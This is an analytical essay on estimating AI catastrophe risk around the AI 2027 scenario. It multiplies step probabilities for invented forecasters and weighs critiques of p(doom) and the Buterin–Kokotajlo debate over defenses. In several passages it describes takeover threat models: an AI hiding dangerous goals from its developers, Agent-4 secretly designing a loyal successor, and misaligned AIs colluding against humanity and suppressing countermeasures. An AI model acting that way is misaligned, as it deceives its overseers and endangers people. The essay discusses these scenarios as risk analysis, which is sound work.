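For the "race" ending of *AI 2027* to come true, four things have to happen. AI has to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work. At least one such AI has to have goals that give it a reason to take control. It has to succeed, and its takeover has to end in extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A reader who estimates the chance of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, can multiply the four:

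P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(dangerous goals) × P(takeover) × P(extinction or permanent collapse)

Ruth and Karl are invented readers whose forecasts run to 2100. Their figures for powerful AI are the medians of the concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 debate. The other figures are invented.

| Step | Ruth | Karl | Ruth's figure divided by Karl's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 88% | 90% | 0.98 |
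| Dangerous goals | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Takeover | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Extinction or permanent collapse | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| All four | 21% | 0.09% | 235 |

Karl is slightly more confident than Ruth that powerful AI will arrive, but this has little effect on his estimate, which would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1% if he became certain. Convincing him that it will arrive in 2027 instead of 2060 would raise the estimate no further, unless the earlier date also changed his later answers. It might, because developers would have less time to make AI safe and there would be more years before 2100 for things to go wrong. If the earlier date doubled his probabilities for dangerous goals and takeover, his estimate would be 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.4%, about a fiftieth of Ruth's.

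Ruth and Karl disagree most about takeover. If Ruth adopted Karl's 5% for that step and changed nothing else, her estimate would fall from 21% to 1.8%. If Karl adopted her 60%, his would rise to 1.1%. Neither the timeline model nor METR's measurements contain information about this step.

Someone who finds Ruth and Karl equally convincing should put the risk at 10.6%, halfway between their totals. Averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives only 4.3%, because it ignores that high answers at one step go with high answers at the others. Bates multiplied uncertain factors in this way in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry, and reached a best estimate of about 1.6%. He warned that averages mislead when the factors could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The 10.6% is the right figure for calculating expected losses, but it is neither Ruth's estimate nor Karl's.

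### What detail does to a story

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The typical answer (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

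Those answers cannot both be right, for the same reason that Linda, in Marcus's critique, cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI risk, describes the Poland experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy* and asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

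AI 2027 includes many details, and each uncertain one lowers the probability of the whole scenario. If a reader gives AI takeover a 20% chance, and thinks that one takeover in ten would involve biological weapons and that one in ten of those would happen in 2030, then the reader should give a takeover with biological weapons in 2030 a 0.2% chance. If the story feels more likely than that, the reason is probably its vividness.

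Counting cases instead of estimating probabilities can reduce the error. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post describes work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who asked people how many members of a group fitted each description. Only 13% committed the fallacy. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine a thousand futures, count those in which AI takes over, and count how many of these include a stolen model or a biological weapon.

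However, the Poland result shows only that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, not which group was wrong. Perhaps the analysts who gave 0.14% had not thought of Poland. If an invasion followed by a suspension really had a 0.47% chance, then a suspension for any reason had at least that chance, and 0.14% was too low. Adding detail to a story never makes it more probable, but it can alert readers to a possibility they had overlooked. Someone who had always pictured a dangerous AI escaping from its company might not have considered Agent-4's plan to stay there and design a successor loyal to it. That reader has good reason to raise their estimate of takeover, even if they think the rest of the plot is silly.

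Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios lead people to overrate the probability of a chain of likely steps relative to that of an outcome that can happen in many ways, each unlikely. This bias could make *AI 2027* more frightening than it should be, because its plot could fail in many mundane ways. The bias could also lead readers to overlook catastrophes that would unfold differently.

### One story or many

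Proponents answer that the scenario represents many similar paths. Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce it as "one of many possible futures", which they made concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized the scenario's ending. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike, but still thought humanity's position would be grim. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that refuting one method proves little, because a superintelligence would probably find a better one than any that people can imagine.

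Suppose a hostile AI has four independent ways to take over, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, which is close to Ruth's figure. If one safeguard, such as keeping AI out of weapons and power stations, would stop all four, then the four ways are not independent and the chance could be as low as 20%.

The defense works well for details such as the chemical spray, but not for steps that every story in the family shares, such as an AI hiding dangerous goals from its developers until it is too late. Someone who thinks that step is unlikely can reject the whole family. There is also a large family of stories in which people notice in time, and nobody has counted the stories in either family.

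### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor would say Ruth and Karl are both guessing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, the possible comparisons include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

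Another way is to calculate from a theory. No asteroid has ever caused human extinction, but physicists can work out how the frequency of impacts falls with size and how large an impact must be to darken the sky. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that people who begin with different assumptions must eventually agree as they observe more asteroids. People who disagree about what kind of thing AI is have no comparable data to bring them into agreement.

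The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would score higher. So no real record could show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million.

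Narayanan and Kapoor also say that p(doom) estimates mislead officials. They think people express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimate is about a thousand times lower.

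The objection came back in autumn 2026, after Hubinger's post. Shendruk called p(doom) a "hunch with a percent sign" and said averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. Harford asked what the forecasts are for, and listed uses that have little to do with accuracy, such as small talk, getting attention and building a reputation. He doubted that a "ritual exchange" of estimates was a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI.

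Much of this is right. Nobody can defend the difference between 0.09% and 0.2%, and a politician who hears "10%" should ask where it came from. But people who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk when they decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety program would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe would cost only one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion. The program is worth its price if the risk is above 0.1%, because 0.1% × 10% × $100 trillion = $10 billion. A government that accepts these assumptions but rejects the program as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if nobody in it has mentioned a probability.

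Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because someone can keep enlarging the loss, such as by counting everyone who might ever be born, until even a tiny probability justifies almost anything. That is a good reason not to decide by formula alone, but it doesn't show how a government could decide without any view of the odds.

They also rely on rough odds. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asks in a comment below the essay how they can be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. They would presumably answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle of government, but it doesn't help determine how large the risk is. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if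 the risk is negligible. Seth Baum similarly argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. Ruth and Karl can both support a cheap program even if they still disagree.

Forecasters could also report their ignorance separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. One face in six is known to have a star, so the Belief in a star is one in six. The three hidden faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone who judged only by the visible faces would put the probability at one in three.

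Lohn shows that the concerned group's 25% could mean very different things. If C is the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and N is the evidence that it won't, the probability is C/(C + N), and the remainder is ignorance. A person with C at 25% and N at 75% claims to know a great deal. A person with C at 0.1% and N at 0.3% also gets 25% but admits to being 99.6% ignorant. The second person should be much more willing to pay for research and to change their mind afterwards. Lohn's figures are as subjective as any p(doom), so they don't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but they would show how much ignorance is behind a 25% estimate.

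### Using stories to test plans

Harford prefers scenarios, and takes his example from a 1996 book by Kees van der Heijden. Planners at a large manufacturer of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company making the wrong machines, so Harford suggests that the planners should have hired a science-fiction writer.

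Readers can use *AI 2027* to find weaknesses in a policy without estimating any probabilities, even if they give its plot no chance of coming true. For example, a law might bar a company from using a new model for research until outside experts have examined it for six months. In the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, so the American government would be under enormous pressure to waive the law just when it mattered. The law's drafters might then add a matching agreement with China, or pay for evaluators who can finish in three weeks.

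Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 superintelligence would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. For example, an emergency halt that companies can sustain for only six months might suit a 2027 timeline but fail on a longer one.

People who plan with scenarios still have to judge how likely each one is. Every plan fails in some imaginable future, and a ministry with a limited budget must choose which futures to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a claim that nobody should plan around is that aliens will land, and the reason to leave it out is that it is very unlikely.

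*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses combining the two methods by asking how likely an outcome is if a government adopts a policy and how likely it is if the government does not. These forecasts can mislead when the policy is a response to danger. If governments pause AI only after something alarming has happened, the forecast risk may be higher in futures with a pause than in futures without one, even though pausing helps. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. AI forecasters now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional ones. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, adds that forecasters are still weak on questions about AI itself.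 In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### What readers disputed in the scenario

Most critics of *AI 2027*, including titotal, disputed its dates for the arrival of powerful AI. Marcus, the best-known timeline skeptic to respond, disputed both the dates and the claim that AI would have dangerous goals. Buterin summarizes a common argument for later dates, that language models recombine what they have seen, while original thought requires methods nobody has invented yet. On this view, people who expect powerful AI soon are repeating the mistake of those who saw the first calculators and assumed machines would soon do every other kind of thinking. The argument was reasonable in 2025, but it is much harder to defend now that AI systems have produced hundreds of new mathematical results. It may still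 hold for work whose results are hard to check.

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) is about takeover and extinction. He expects powerful AI later than 2027 but sets that aside, along with the question of whether superintelligence would be dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can install filters and lamps in people's buildings.

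Buterin guesses that cleaner air might cut disease transmission to a quarter, instant testing to a third of that, and stronger immune defenses by a further factor of 1.5, which makes an 18-fold reduction. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out. He admits that these factors do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, which is life built from mirror-image molecules.

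He is also optimistic about defending against hacking. Attackers may find many flaws at first, but if good bug-finding AI is available to everyone, developers will find the flaws before they release the software. Against manipulation, he wants each person, or at least each important official, to have a loyal AI that checks what other AIs tell them. He argues that an AI which already holds a powerful position might not attack at all if the attack had a high chance of even partly failing, though he does not promise that people would win such a conflict.

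If Ruth accepted arguments like these and lowered her figure for takeover from 60% to 20%, her overall estimate would drop from 21% to 7%, which is more than any revision of the dates could lower it.

Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI could defeat any particular attack if it had time to prepare, but he expected no such AI to exist. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies and their AIs absorb or crush their competitors, so misaligned systems produce nearly all the major inventions and can quietly avoid developing any that would stop them. He thought even a friendly rival would probably lose if it were six months behind. A country such as France that resisted hackers would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

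Others in the discussion were less sure. The researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that a takeover and the rollout of physical defenses would both take years, which makes a six-month lag look tolerable. He also asked why misaligned AIs would make deals only with one another, when one might gain by informing on the rest. The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the AIs would more likely cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils, since people probably wouldn't offer them a large share of future resources. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

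Yudkowsky's example is a fair warning that a possible defense may arrive late or not at all, and Buterin concedes that many of his would be hard to deploy on a short timeline. The rest of the argument depends on whether at least one trustworthy AI will be nearly as capable as the leading one. Buterin set aside the question of whether AIs will have dangerous goals, but his defenses depend on the answer. If the same training methods gave every leading AI bad goals, nobody would have a loyal one to install the filters. This is also why Karl and Ruth should not estimate the chance of takeover separately from the chance of misalignment, since an AI is more likely to succeed if most of its rivals are misaligned too.

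Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story in a few pages, showing who builds the defenses and when, and predicted that Buterin would find this difficult. This is a good use of a scenario, but the challenge applies to both sides, since *AI 2027* gives little detail about how the other companies disappear.

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about takeover but agree on some policy questions. Both are wary of building one dominant AI and hoping that it turns out well, and Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-source AI could be risky. They differed over whether protection can replace enforcement. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt wolves. Kokotajlo replied that societies catch murderers because they cannot give everyone body armor, and that at least the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy.

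### Reactions to the November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues revised their dates for the arrival of powerful AI after METR's study of Anthropic. They called for an industry-wide pause because of these new dates and their existing view that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If such an AI arrives in 2027 and helps design its own successors while misaligned, they expect humanity to be in "an extremely bad position".

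How much that should alarm someone depends on how likely they think the later steps are. Suppose the news raised both Ruth's and Karl's chance of powerful AI by 2030 from 30% to 70%, and suppose any catastrophe would follow quickly. Ruth's risk by 2030 would rise from 7% to 17%, while Karl's would rise from 0.03% to 0.07%. Even if Ruth became certain that powerful AI would arrive this century, her risk for the whole century would rise only from 21% to 24%. The news mainly makes her expect the danger sooner, which is a strong reason to act sooner. Karl can accept everything in METR's report without becoming much more worried.

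The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was among those who changed their views, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Christiano went further and thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months. His forecast covers powerful AI, dangerous goals and takeover together, but not whether people would survive.

Mowshowitz thinks the new dates move in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He is also unimpressed that so many people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He largely agrees with AI 2027 about the danger, since he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go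 well if somebody built it in 2027.

Tadepalli did not accept the new forecast. He doubts the size of Anthropic's speed-up, but his most important reason is a separate one. He divides the forecast's first step into two parts. AI might automate AI research, and it might then become better than experts at virtually everything. METR measured progress only toward automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence later often accept that AI research will speed up but argue that progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027. If it then has an 80% chance of producing the broader kind of AI before the year ends, the chance of both is 48%, well inside the forecast's range of 35–65%. If the second chance is only 20%, the chance of both is 12%. Tadepalli finds the data bottleneck plausible but says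 he has not studied it enough to take a firm position, so this is more a gap in the case for the forecast than a refutation of it.

He also points to Google DeepMind, which many people, including him, had written off. He asks how Google's public models caught up in the autumn if better internal models were allowing Anthropic and OpenAI to pull away. Google may still be behind on unreleased models. But its progress matters for Buterin's argument as well as for the dates, because Kokotajlo had said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while progress was fastest. A close race would help only if at least one of those companies had an AI that people could trust.

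Wennerberg, who writes as an outsider, reacted differently. He declined to judge whether the forecast was true and thought its authors were sincere, but their manner puzzled him. Most people who believed there was a 10–50% chance of extinction next year would be beside themselves, he wrote, yet safety researchers publish charts and carefully qualified posts. He found the protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe. The researchers' calm may well explain why a figure such as Shlegeris's 20% persuades so few people outside the field. It does not bear on any of the four steps, since a calm researcher and a frantic one could have the same evidence.
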